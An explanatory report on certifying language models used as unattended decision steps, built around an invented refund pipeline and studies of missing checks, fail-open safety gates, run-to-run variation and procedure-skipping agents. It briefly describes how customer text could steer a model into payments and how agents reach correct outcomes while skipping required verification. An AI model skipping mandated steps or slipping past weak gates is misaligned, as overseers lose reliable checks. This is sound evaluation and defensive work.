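# Certifying language models used as automated decision steps in agentic pipelines

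## What is an automated decision step, and what would it mean to certify one?

An automated decision step is a point in a program where a language model's answer determines what the program does next. A language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation of it. Developers first used these models mainly to write text for people to read, but many programs now also use them to make decisions that ordinary code used to make, such as which category a case belongs to. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model extracting the user's intent where a parser once did, choosing the next tool where a dispatcher did, and judging whether an action is allowed where a policy check did. They use the term "call site" for the place in the code that sends the request to the model and acts on the reply.

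Developers can rely on conventional code because anyone can read the rule it follows, and the rule will give the same result tomorrow. A language model's decisions are not set by rules that someone can read in its code. Its answers vary from run to run, the text it reads can steer them, and testing can only sample them. Certifying a decision step still means making a dependable claim about how often it goes wrong and on which cases, and giving the evidence for that claim.

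### A refund pipeline

Suppose an online retailer receives 2,000 refund claims a day and handles each one with a program that calls a language model four times.

1. Extraction. The model reads the customer's message and fills in a record: item, price, delivery date, fault, date of the claim.
2. Classification. The model labels the claim as a faulty item, a lost parcel, a change of mind and so on.
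3. Policy judgment. The model compares the record and the label with the retailer's refund policy and answers "covered" or "not covered".
4. Payment. The model approves or refuses the refund, and the program pays or sends a refusal.

This is a pipeline, a sequence of steps in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are downstream of step 1, so if step 1 misreads a delivery date, the error carries into all three. No person reads the intermediate answers.

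The example is invented but ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* gives refund approval in customer service as a typical job for such a system. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance were processed fully automatically in 2025, a figure that covers any kind of technology. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a more cautious system in Australia, in which seven AI agents work through food spoilage claims and a person then makes the final payout decision. Payments executives interviewed in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* expect software to take over routine approvals and people to keep handling the exceptions.

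### Why the same claim can get two answers

The text that the program sends to the model is the prompt. For step 3 it holds the policy, the record, the label and an instruction to answer with one of two verdicts. The model does not look the verdict up. It computes a score z for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the standard formula:

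p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. The program then samples the next token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible for a certain claim, one starting each verdict, and "covered" scores one point higher. At T = 1, the probability of "covered" is 0.73, so if 100 customers filed that identical claim, about 27 would get a refusal. At T = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.88. As T approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, and the model should give the same verdict every time.

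Numerical effects and the way a provider's servers group requests into batches can change a model's result even under settings meant to be deterministic (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, 2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes the variation that remains at temperature 0 to the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. It also notes that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several kinds of processor and batch sizes, and found that run-to-run differences were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In the refund pipeline, this means that chance mostly affects decisions on borderline claims.

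However, Mandl and colleagues suggest comparing only the properties that later processing uses. Two replies from step 3 that differ in wording are equivalent if both come out as "covered", because the program does the same thing next. Repeatability doesn't show correctness, since a step can give the same wrong verdict every time. A bare verdict also discards the probability behind it, so 0.51 and 0.99 can both end up as "covered". *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) criticizes models that must always choose yes or no for this reason, and proposes a third output, deferral, which sends the case to a person or another system.

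### Fixed workflows and agents

The refund pipeline is what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a workflow, because predefined code paths determine which model call comes when. Developers can add a check, called a gate, between two steps to stop, correct or pass on an output. A gate after step 1 might reject any record without a delivery date.

Anthropic uses "agent" to mean a system in which the model directs its own process. The retailer could build one by giving a model the goal "resolve this claim" and tools to look up an order, open the policy, write to the customer and pay a refund. A tool call is a reply that gives a function's name and arguments, such as the payment function with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. The agent may check the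 delivery date and reread the policy before paying one claim, and pay the next immediately.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to start with workflows because they are predictable, testable and cheaper. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) says that in an agent run entirely by a model, "every step rides on a sampled decision". It proposes a middle way in which ordinary code controls the order of work but a model's judgment can trigger further functions, so the full set of calls is determined only at run time.

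This difference affects what can be certified. In the workflow, step 3 receives one record per claim and returns one verdict, so the retailer can collect a thousand pairs of record and verdict and have people mark them. The agent has no equivalent step, and may consider the policy three times on one claim and never on another. Certification can then cover only something that each relevant run must pass through, such as the call that pays the money, or the final outcome.

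### Testing, evaluation and certification

Testing measures how a step behaves on particular cases. The retailer runs the policy step on 1,000 claims, compares its verdicts with those of trained reviewers, and counts 12 errors. Evaluation means judging whether that result is good enough for the intended use. The answer depends on more than the count, because 12 errors in 1,000 may be acceptable for kettle refunds but not for surgery. Certification is a bounded statement, backed by evidence, about how the step will behave on claims that nobody has checked.

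Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, explain why an operator needs the last of these. They study automatic judges that decide whether an AI agent completed its task. Most earlier work on such judges reports how well they agree with people, but a team deciding whether to switch a judge on needs to know how much work it can hand over to the judge before the mistakes exceed what the team can tolerate. The answer has to hold "on the next batch, not just the last".

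ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, is stricter about who can certify. It defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. The later steps are a review of the results, a decision, and an attestation, which is the issue of a statement that the object fulfils specified requirements. A provider's statement about its own product is a "declaration", even if the provider hires a consultant whom it controls. The standard reserves "certification" for attestation by an independent third party with no user interest in the object. Researchers such as Gan and colleagues use "certificate" for the statistical claim, whoever makes it, and that wider sense is more convenient for decision steps. Third-party certification is then the special case in which an outside body attests to the claim.

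A claim can be vague even if an outside body attests to it, or precise and well evidenced even if a company makes it about itself. Anyone offered a commercial certificate for an AI agent has reason to check both what it claims and who signed it. ISO/IEC note that even a proper attestation does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

### The parts of a certificate

Gan and colleagues write the core of the claim as Pr(err > α) ≤ δ, where err is the true error rate of whatever the procedure certifies, α is the error budget, or the highest error rate that the certificate permits, and δ is the risk that the procedure certifies something with an error rate above α. The confidence level is 1 − δ. The rest of a certificate specifies what err refers to. A complete certificate for the policy step of the refund pipeline could look like this.

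| Part | Certificate for step 3 |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One dated model version; prompt no. 14; refund policy of 1 September 2026; temperature 0; no tools; one call per claim |
| Population of inputs | Claims of up to $200 from the web form, as steps 1 and 2 pass them on, in the mix of September to November 2026 |
| Error | A verdict that differs from the one two trained reviewers reach from the same record and policy (a third settles disagreements); an unreadable reply also counts |
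| Error budget | α = 2% |
| Confidence level | 1 − δ = 95% |
| Evidence | 1,000 claims drawn at random from the population; 12 errors; upper limit on the error rate about 1.9% |
| Voiding events | Any change to the model, prompt, settings, policy or steps 1 and 2; a new product line or sales channel; 12 or more errors in a monthly check of 300 fresh claims |

The upper limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for calculating how high a true rate could be from a sample count. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, also uses it. The observed rate of 1.2% must be well below the 2% budget because samples vary. A step that errs on 2% of claims would make 12 or fewer errors in about 4% of such samples, which is within the permitted 5%. With 13 errors, the upper limit would exceed 2% and the step would not be certified.

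The configuration includes the prompt, model version, inference parameters, tools and permissions. Mandl and colleagues recommend recording all of these before a run and holding them fixed during it. Adding a sentence to the prompt creates a new step, and the thousand claims from the old step are not evidence about the new one.

The certificate depends just as much on the population and how the sample is drawn from it. The calculation treats the 1,000 claims as independent. If the sample were instead 50 claims from each of 20 sellers, and decisions about the same seller tended to be right or wrong together, it would provide much less information than 1,000 independent claims. Gan and colleagues found this problem in data where several agents had attempted the same tasks. On one collection of web tasks, the usual certificate allowed a judge to decide 98% of cases automatically. When they resampled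 whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, compared with the 5% the certificate allowed.

The definition of an error depends on two choices. First, the reviewers above read the same record as the model, so if step 1 got the delivery date wrong, step 3 can reach a verdict they count as correct and the customer still loses the refund. The certificate therefore covers only the policy step, not the steps before it. Second, the error rate combines wrongful payments with wrongful refusals. If one claim in ten falls outside the policy, a step with a 2% error rate could be paying a fifth of those claims. Gan and colleagues certify the two kinds of error separately because each carries its own risk.

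A certificate ends when a voiding event occurs. In ISO/IEC terms, surveillance is the repeated checking that keeps a statement valid, suspension temporarily restricts the statement, and withdrawal revokes it.

### When nobody reads the answer

At 2,000 claims a day, a 2% error budget permits 40 wrong verdicts daily. If a clerk read each verdict before payment, they could catch some of the 40 and correct each in a minute. In the unattended pipeline, the retailer pays the claim or sends the refusal before anyone can object. Later complaints mostly reveal wrong refusals, because customers whom the retailer wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

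The 40 errors can also be concentrated in one group of customers. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the prompt's author wrote "30 days of purchase". Every customer whose parcel took a week to arrive and who claimed 33 days after purchase is then wrongly refused. If such claims make up 1% of the total, the step can stay within its error budget, and the certificate remains true, even though every claim in this group is decided wrongly. The program applies one reading to every case, whereas a team of clerks would probably not all misread the rule in the same way, and one of them might ask about it.

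Something close to this happened in a US federal agency in spring 2025. McMahon (2026), the judge's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how Department of Government Efficiency staff chose humanities grants to cancel. One of them pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT with a fixed prompt, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and asked for a yes or no with a brief reason. He did not define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. He incorporated the answers into the termination lists, and more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million were cancelled. McMahon held the terminations unlawful on constitutional and statutory grounds, so the ruling does not measure ChatGPT's accuracy,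 but it does show one undefined term being applied to a whole caseload.

People did handle those lists. The agency's acting head saw them but did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. He objected to some, and the two men running the process overruled him. A person at the end of a pipeline is a safeguard only if they have the information to spot an error and the authority to stop it.

A model can also shape the outcome by choosing which cases people see. US health insurers maintain that AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter responds that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter is not a neutral party, since she is an executive at a firm that manages billing for hospitals and doctors. She says the software approves simple requests without a physician checking a sample of them,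 and sends the rest on for scrutiny. The classification step in the refund pipeline could similarly decide which claims get scrutiny, if the retailer had staff review only those labelled "change of mind". Often no person is involved at all. In the 40 open-source agent systems that Weng and colleagues examined, 48% of model outputs reached control flow or execution, and 73% of those never reached a person.

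## Where do agent systems let a model decide, and what checks the answer?

When a retailer replaces the function that applied its refund policy with a call to a language model, the rest of the program still needs what that function guaranteed, which is a verdict that takes one of two allowed values and is based on a complete record. A model can't guarantee this by itself, so the code around the call has to. Weng and colleagues call the full set of these conditions a contract, which covers what must hold before the call, what the request must contain, and what the program must check before it accepts the reply. For the refund policy step, the contract might require a delivery date in the record, a prompt that states the policy and marks off the customer's message as data, and a reply that reads "covered" or "not covered". Any other reply would go to a clerk.

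Weng and colleagues looked for such contracts at 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems. The systems total 13.4 million lines of code and include coding assistants, research tools, personal assistants and financial analysis programs. They left out plain chatbots and demonstration projects.

### Finding checks that nobody wrote

Reading code shows which checks exist but not which are missing. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a description of what each call site should check that was not based on its code. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did the first pass, and each agent saw only part of the material.

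Static analysis, which examines code without running it, first found 1,226 places that might call a model, and 496 call sites remained after inspection. A model's reply can contain several results with different uses, so the agents split the replies into 917 outputs and traced each one to the parts of the program that use it.

Two agents then wrote the expected contract for each call site. The first read the call site and described its job in terms that would stay true if someone rewrote the prompt, the parser and every existing check. The second saw only this description, listed the ways the job could fail, and proposed constraints to prevent those failures. It kept a constraint only if it could give a concrete failure that would happen without it, and if the constraint allowed every legitimate answer and added something to those already on the list. This produced 2,699 expected constraints.

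A separate agent, which could not see the expected contract, extracted the constraints that the code enforces, 5,017 in total. A final agent compared the two contracts and gave a verdict on each expected constraint. Many implemented constraints had no expected counterpart, so the larger number does not mean that the programs did more than they needed to.

Two of the paper's authors then independently checked the agents' work. They reviewed all the results for most steps and samples for the two largest, and a third author settled their 604 disagreements. They made 17,428 judgments in all. When reviewing the expected contracts, they too did not see the code.

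### Four ways to steer a program

Of the 917 outputs, 437 (48%) reach control flow or execution, meaning they either determine which operations run next or become code that the program runs. Most outputs that pick from a list or assign a label do this. More surprisingly, 40% of the 437 come from requests for open-ended text. The share of outputs that reach control flow or execution also varies widely between systems of the same kind, from 0% to 100% among the software engineering agents.

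Weng and colleagues distinguish four roles in which an output steers the program.

- Action selection (140 outputs in 26 systems). The model picks the next action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs the tool call that the model chooses.
- Gating and judging (72 outputs in 17 systems). The model gives a verdict or score, and the program branches on it. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, a model's verdict on a security policy can block a tool call. The policy step of the refund pipeline has this role.
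- Free-text steering (139 outputs in 20 systems). The model writes ordinary text, and something in the text changes what happens next. Aider, a coding assistant, adds every file that a reply names to the conversation.
- Code execution (66 outputs in 9 systems). The program runs what the model wrote. Khoj, a personal assistant, runs generated Python code in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code can reach.

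The model's role in a step affects how hard the step is to certify. A gate has a short list of possible answers, so reviewers can mark each one right or wrong. Free-text steering has no such list, so a tester of Aider would first have to decide whether mentioning an irrelevant file in passing is an error, although Aider acts on the mention either way.

Of these outputs, 73% never reach a person and go only to other code or other models. In six systems, outputs pass from model to model in chains of up to 12 steps. The share that steers the program rises from 48% to 54% if we also count outputs that reach a decision through such a chain.

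### A safety check that approves by default

The 12-step chain is in STORM, a research program that drafts encyclopedia-style articles. STORM also contains a weak gate. Before starting on a topic, STORM prompts a model to reply "Yes." if the topic is appropriate, or "No." followed by the number of the rule that the topic violates. The code rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and treats every other reply as approval.

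| Reply from the model | What STORM does |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejects |
| "no, this violates reason 2" | Approves |
| "This topic is not appropriate." | Approves |
| "I can't help with that request." | Approves |
| "Nothing here is inappropriate." | Rejects |

The last four replies are invented, but the program's handling of them follows from the code that Weng and colleagues print. In the third and fourth rows, the model's judgment is sound, but the program does the opposite of what the reply says. The fifth reply is a refusal to discuss the topic, which is some evidence that the topic is a bad one.

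An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If the model followed the format on all 1,000 test topics, the gate would look as accurate as the model. If a new model version then began its replies with a short explanation, the gate would approve nearly every topic the model rejected, even though STORM's code hadn't changed. A safer gate would approve only on an exact "Yes." and treat anything else as a rejection or a deferral. If the model wrongly answered "Yes." for a bad topic, this gate would still approve it, and only testing can show how often that happens.

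### Requests, checks and missing capabilities

A program can impose a constraint at one of three levels of assurance. One such constraint is that the refund pipeline's policy step must never pay out money itself.

At the prompt-only level, the prompt includes an instruction not to make payments, and the program never checks that the model complied. The rule fails whenever the model makes a mistake or text in a customer's message leads it to make a payment. At the code-checked level, the program inspects each reply and rejects any payment request, so the rule fails only if the check has a bug. At the capability-bound level, the step has no payment tool, so it cannot pay anyone, whatever the model writes.

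Code enforces most of the constraints that Weng and colleagues extracted (70.5% are code-checked and 7.6% are capability-bound), but nothing verifies 67% of the constraints in prompts. Code can't check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints concern form, such as the length of a list or the exact names allowed in it, and a few lines of code could check those. For example, TradingAgents, a system in which several models discuss a possible trade, prompts its market analyst for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

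The code that handles model replies mostly keeps the program running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors and retries, but only 114 that compare a value with an allowed list or range. Developers don't protect decisions more carefully than other outputs, either. Capability-bound constraints make up 6.7% of constraints at call sites where the reply determines what the program does next, and 9.8% elsewhere.

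### Having checks and having enough of them

Code checks run both before and after the model call at 82% of call sites, but the systems still fall short on 63% of the constraints in the expected contracts. The usual problem is partial coverage (39% of all expected constraints), where a check exists but misses some values, conditions or paths through the program. For another 15%, nothing in the code corresponds to the constraint. The shortfall is largest for replies, at 72%, even though code checks almost every constraint that developers did impose on them. Programs tend to check whether a reply parses, but much less often check whether its content is acceptable.

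Only 5.3% of call sites satisfy their whole contract. This adds little to the 63% figure, because an all-or-nothing score will be low for any program that misses more than half of its constraints. Weng and colleagues derived a median of four constraints for each job a call site does. A site with an independent 37% chance of meeting each of four constraints would meet all four about 2% of the time. The median call site meets a third of its contract, which is a more useful figure.

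Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps. The table gives an invented equivalent of each in the refund pipeline.

| Pattern | Gaps | What it would look like in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | 330 | The policy step runs on a record with no delivery date |
| Unchecked content | 253 | The program accepts a delivery date that appears nowhere in the customer's message |
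| Partial format check | 249 | The program checks that a price is present but not that it is a number |
| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt does not say whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | An empty reply counts as "covered" |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The program runs any function that the reply names, including ones it never offered |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | The program checks the amount on the first attempt but not on a retry |
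| Faulty request assembly | 93 | Nothing separates the customer's message from the instructions |
| Over-broad authority | 90 | The classification step can also issue payments |
| Prompt-only check | 43 | The prompt sets a $200 limit that no code enforces |

A decision step that fails open, approving the action when its check fails, can also disable other safeguards. Gemini CLI has an optional policy check that asks a model to answer allow, deny or ask the user. The code returns "allow" if the reply is empty, the reply does not parse or the request to the model fails. Five of the six paths through the code end in approval. Two later guards would block the action if the policy check crashed, but they never act because the check returns an ordinary "allow" when it fails. A retailer that built its policy step this way would approve every claim during an outage at its model provider. A certificate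 based on a sample from normal days would not cover such an outage.

### Do the gaps cause failures?

Weng and colleagues next checked by hand which of the 1,697 gaps could cause a security failure in a running system. Most could not, often because another check caught the bad value. For 114 gaps, the missing constraint would have blocked or at least narrowed the path to a failure. These gaps represented 60 distinct weaknesses, 38 of which produced the failure in tests. Some needed no attacker. For example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, chose a tool outside the candidate list in all five runs because the model made up a name that happened to exist in the full catalog.

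Small code changes that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38 original failures and fully fixed 23 of the weaknesses. Several of the other 15 were only partly fixed because fixing them completely would require judging what a text means, which a simple rule cannot do.

Of the 22 weaknesses that did not cause a failure, 15 were harmless only because the model, or a safety layer at its provider, refused to produce the bad value. That protection may disappear with a different model, whereas a check in code stays in place. This is a strong reason to void a certificate when the model changes.

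However, the screening was designed for security, so it excluded gaps that only caused a failed run or a lower-quality result. A wrongly refused refund would count as a lower-quality result, so the figure of 114 doesn't measure how many gaps could cause wrong decisions. An ambiguous prompt may lead a model to misjudge every parcel that took a week to arrive, even if an attacker couldn't exploit it.

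### How far the numbers can be trusted

Models did most of the first-pass analysis, and all the agents ran on the same model, so they could share blind spots. Human review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the reviewers judged constraints that an agent had already drafted. They could and did add items, but it is easier to accept a plausible draft than to notice what it leaves out. The reviewers agreed closely as measured by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance (0.91 to 0.99). Cohen's kappa, another common measure, was only 0.33 for whether the job descriptions were free of details from the code. Weng and colleagues explain that kappa can be low when nearly all items get the same verdict, as happened here. When they removed the 48 descriptions that reviewers had flagged, the 63% figure changed by less than one percentage point.

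The 63% figure depends on a judgment about what each call site should check, so a stricter or more lenient analyst would have reached a different number. Tracing outputs requires less judgment, since it mostly records what the code does. The 38 failures are the firmest result, because the authors produced them by hand in running code.

It is less clear how far the results apply to businesses. Popular open-source agents are often general tools that people run on their own computers, whereas a claims pipeline does one job at a company with lawyers and auditors. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of those who answered a question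 about evaluation relied on people to check outputs. More than half of the systems served the company's own employees, which limits the damage from a mistake.

The two studies measured different things, so this finding doesn't show that these teams are more cautious than the open-source projects. Weng and colleagues asked whether a person sees a particular output, and Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent takes before a person gets involved. The refund pipeline has four steps, so it would fall within the ten-step limit if a clerk approved each payment at the end, even if the clerk never saw the record or the label behind the recommendation. One of the interviewed teams had built an agent for insurance approvals that looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It completes each task on its own, and the team learns about errors only later, from financial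 losses or delays for patients.

Fifteen of the 20 teams also had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in live use. These methods can improve a system, but they do not produce the marked random sample that a certified error rate requires. Pan and colleagues collected their data partly through their own professional networks. They did so between April and November 2025, so companies may well give agents more freedom by now.

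### Unattended decisions in finance, claims and moderation

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), provides newer figures. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. These results describe only the firms that took part.

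The new figure of 2% is a share of firms. The previous survey, in 2024, also produced a figure of 2%, but Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that this was the share of AI uses that made decisions fully autonomously. The matching figures therefore don't show that autonomy has stood still. The 2024 survey also found some automated decision-making in 55% of uses. A firm can have no broadly autonomous agents and still let a model make many small decisions inside a workflow.

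Firms often rely on vendors to tell them how well such a system works. Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contract terms for the third-party systems that mattered most to them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA's observations from testing firms in 2026 include monitoring that did not keep up as systems changed and automated customer journeys that went live without sufficient testing.

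Review by a person may also become less common as a safeguard. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from banks and insurers said that agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of the firms surveyed by Hong Kong's securities regulator in 2026 used agents and another 25% were piloting them. The regulator wants controls to match a system's authority and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output.

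In most published examples of claims handling, people still make the decisions. Allianz Partners used agents to cut processing from days to minutes while leaving decisions to people, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that processes medical records for insurers. It doesn't specify when a low confidence score or a complicated file should send a case to a person, and a retailer would have to decide this before turning on its own policy step.

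*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. A model has labeled a random sample every day for more than a year. Before launch, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three people, and staff keep checking the model's quality afterwards. Pinterest uses the labels for this estimate, not to decide what to remove.

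The arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose 1,000 views in a million go to content that breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even if it catches every real violation, it also flags 999 harmless views, so about half of its flags are wrong. Dobi and colleagues give a formula that corrects the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the rate of false flags and r is the share of real violations that the model catches. With f at 0.1% and r at 100%, the formula corrects a flagged share of just under 0.2% to the true 0.1%. It corrects only the total and does not identify which flags were wrong. A program that removed content based on the same labels would also remove the harmless items, which make up nearly half of those flagged.

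## What must a test of a single decision step measure?

In the Pinterest arithmetic, the model labels 99.9% of views correctly, yet about half of its flags are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, stays high despite these errors because almost every view is harmless. A test of a decision step therefore has to count each kind of error separately. It also has to check whether the step gives the same answer to the same input, whether it follows any required procedure, and how far the testers can trust the labels they compare its answers with.

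### Equal accuracy, different costs

Suppose the retailer tries two models in the policy step on the same 1,000 claims. The policy covers 900 of them and excludes 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 890 | 898 |
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 2 |
| Correct refusals | 98 | 90 |
| Wrong approvals | 2 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Precision of refusals | 91% | 98% |
| Recall of refusals | 98% | 90% |

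Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, and recall is the share of excluded refund claims that the model refuses. Model A refuses nearly all the excluded claims, but one in eleven of the claims it refuses is valid. Model B rarely refuses a valid claim but approves one in ten excluded claims. A program that approved every claim would have 90% accuracy but zero recall.

To choose between the models, the retailer has to put a cost on each error:

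expected cost per claim = (wrong approvals × a + wrong refusals × r) / number of claims

Suppose a wrong approval costs a = $80, the average refund, and a wrong refusal costs r = $20, the cost of complaints and lost customers minus the refund the retailer kept. Model A's errors then cost $0.36 per claim and model B's cost $0.84. At 2,000 claims a day, the difference is $960 a day.

The ranking depends on whose costs the retailer counts. A wrongly refused customer also loses $80. If r includes that loss, it rises to $100, and model B becomes the cheaper choice at $1.00 per claim against $1.16. These figures leave out what customers gain when the retailer wrongly pays them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) discusses this conflict of interest. An organization may prefer errors whose costs fall on other people, or errors that its overseers are less likely to notice. Uneven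 error rates can also be legitimate, since one kind of error may do more harm or be harder to prevent. But if a retailer publishes only an accuracy figure, outsiders can't tell which kind of error it chose to reduce.

Real models differ far more than the two in the table. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a single non-expert reviewer on adult content that experts had labeled. With prompts meant to limit false alarms (harmless content flagged as a violation), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar accuracy, 5.8 and 6.7 percentage points below the reviewer's. But GPT-5 missed more violations than the reviewer (by 10.3 points) and raised slightly fewer false alarms, while Gemini missed fewer violations (by 17.3 points) and raised far more false alarms (by 39.9 points). A prompt meant to balance the two errors reversed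 GPT-5's pattern, so that it missed fewer violations than the reviewer and raised more false alarms.

Pinterest's test set contains roughly as many violations as harmless items and deliberately includes many rare and difficult cases. This helps find weaknesses, but the resulting accuracy and precision figures don't apply to live traffic. The same applies to refunds. Model A wrongly refuses 1.1% of covered claims. If the policy excluded only one claim in a hundred, the precision of its refusals would fall from 91% to about 47% with no change to the model.

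### The same step, run twice

A scoping review maps the research on a broad question. Reviewers first decide from titles and abstracts which articles to read in full, and a rejected article usually gets no second look, which makes screening similar to an unattended decision step. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) examines this screening in a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. The review's lead screened 1,131 records, and four student assistants divided the same records among themselves. Three models (ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then screened them in seven complete runs through their ordinary web interfaces. The lead read the full text of 859 records that at least one of four preselected screenings had kept, and judged 316 of them eligible.

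Two of the GPT-5.4 runs, one day apart, used the same prompt, files and record order. They gave the same decision on 91.7% of all records and disagreed on the other 94. Of those 94 records, 29 were eligible, so the choice of run determined whether about one in eleven eligible articles stayed in the review. The totals don't show this disagreement, because the first run kept 261 of the eligible records and the second kept 262.

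Overall agreement can look high because it includes cases that don't matter much. More than half of the agreement between these runs comes from records that both rejected. In the refund pipeline, two runs could agree on 98% of claims and still disagree on 20 of the 100 excluded ones. The retailer should run the same claims more than once, list those whose verdict changed, and report the share of changed verdicts separately for covered and excluded claims.

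Testers of agents that complete longer tasks often report how many tasks the agent completes on every attempt. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran each task in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts at the retail tasks and completed 58% of the tasks all four times. If each attempt at every task had an independent 79% chance of success, it would have completed 39% of the tasks all four times. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a tester can look for what those tasks have in common.

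In the literature study, both GPT-5.4 runs missed the same 40 of the 316 eligible records, so comparing the runs could not reveal those errors. Keeping every record that either run kept would have retained the other 276. The lead and the assistants agreed much less often than the two runs did, on 72.8% of records, but together they found 310 of the eligible records. This required reading 647 full articles instead of 548.

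The study also shows that you can learn little about a decision system from the name of its model. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% of the eligible records when it received files of about 100 records, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 in one file. For Gemini 3, the figures were 77.2% and 66.1%. Figalová and colleagues therefore treat the whole workflow as the unit of evaluation, including how records go in and how answers become decisions.

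The researchers ran only one exact repeat, and the provider could have changed something overnight. They used the default settings, so a retailer that sets the temperature to 0 might get more consistent answers. They didn't vary file size separately from everything else, so they can't say why the single large file did worse. Nobody checked the full text of the 209 records that all four preselected screenings had rejected, so the true recall of every screening is probably somewhat lower than reported.

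### Right answers from skipped procedures

Some decisions must follow a procedure as well as reach the right outcome. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight requirements for a retailer's refund agent. For example, the agent must verify who the customer is before acting on an order, and must refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorized. If the agent pays a valid claim without verifying who filed it, a test that checks only the outcome will count the payment as correct.

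Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often this happens by running 15,475 trials across 13 domains of SOP-Bench, a set of written business procedures with simulated tools. The table gives the results for the 90 tasks in one domain, know_your_business, where the agent has to verify a business customer. "Ungrounded" means the answer was correct but the agent had not followed the procedure.

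| Model | Whole procedure in the prompt: correct | Ungrounded | One step at a time: correct | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

To decide whether an agent followed the procedure, Schabert and Peters compare the set of tools it called, C, with the set it was supposed to call, N:

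coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

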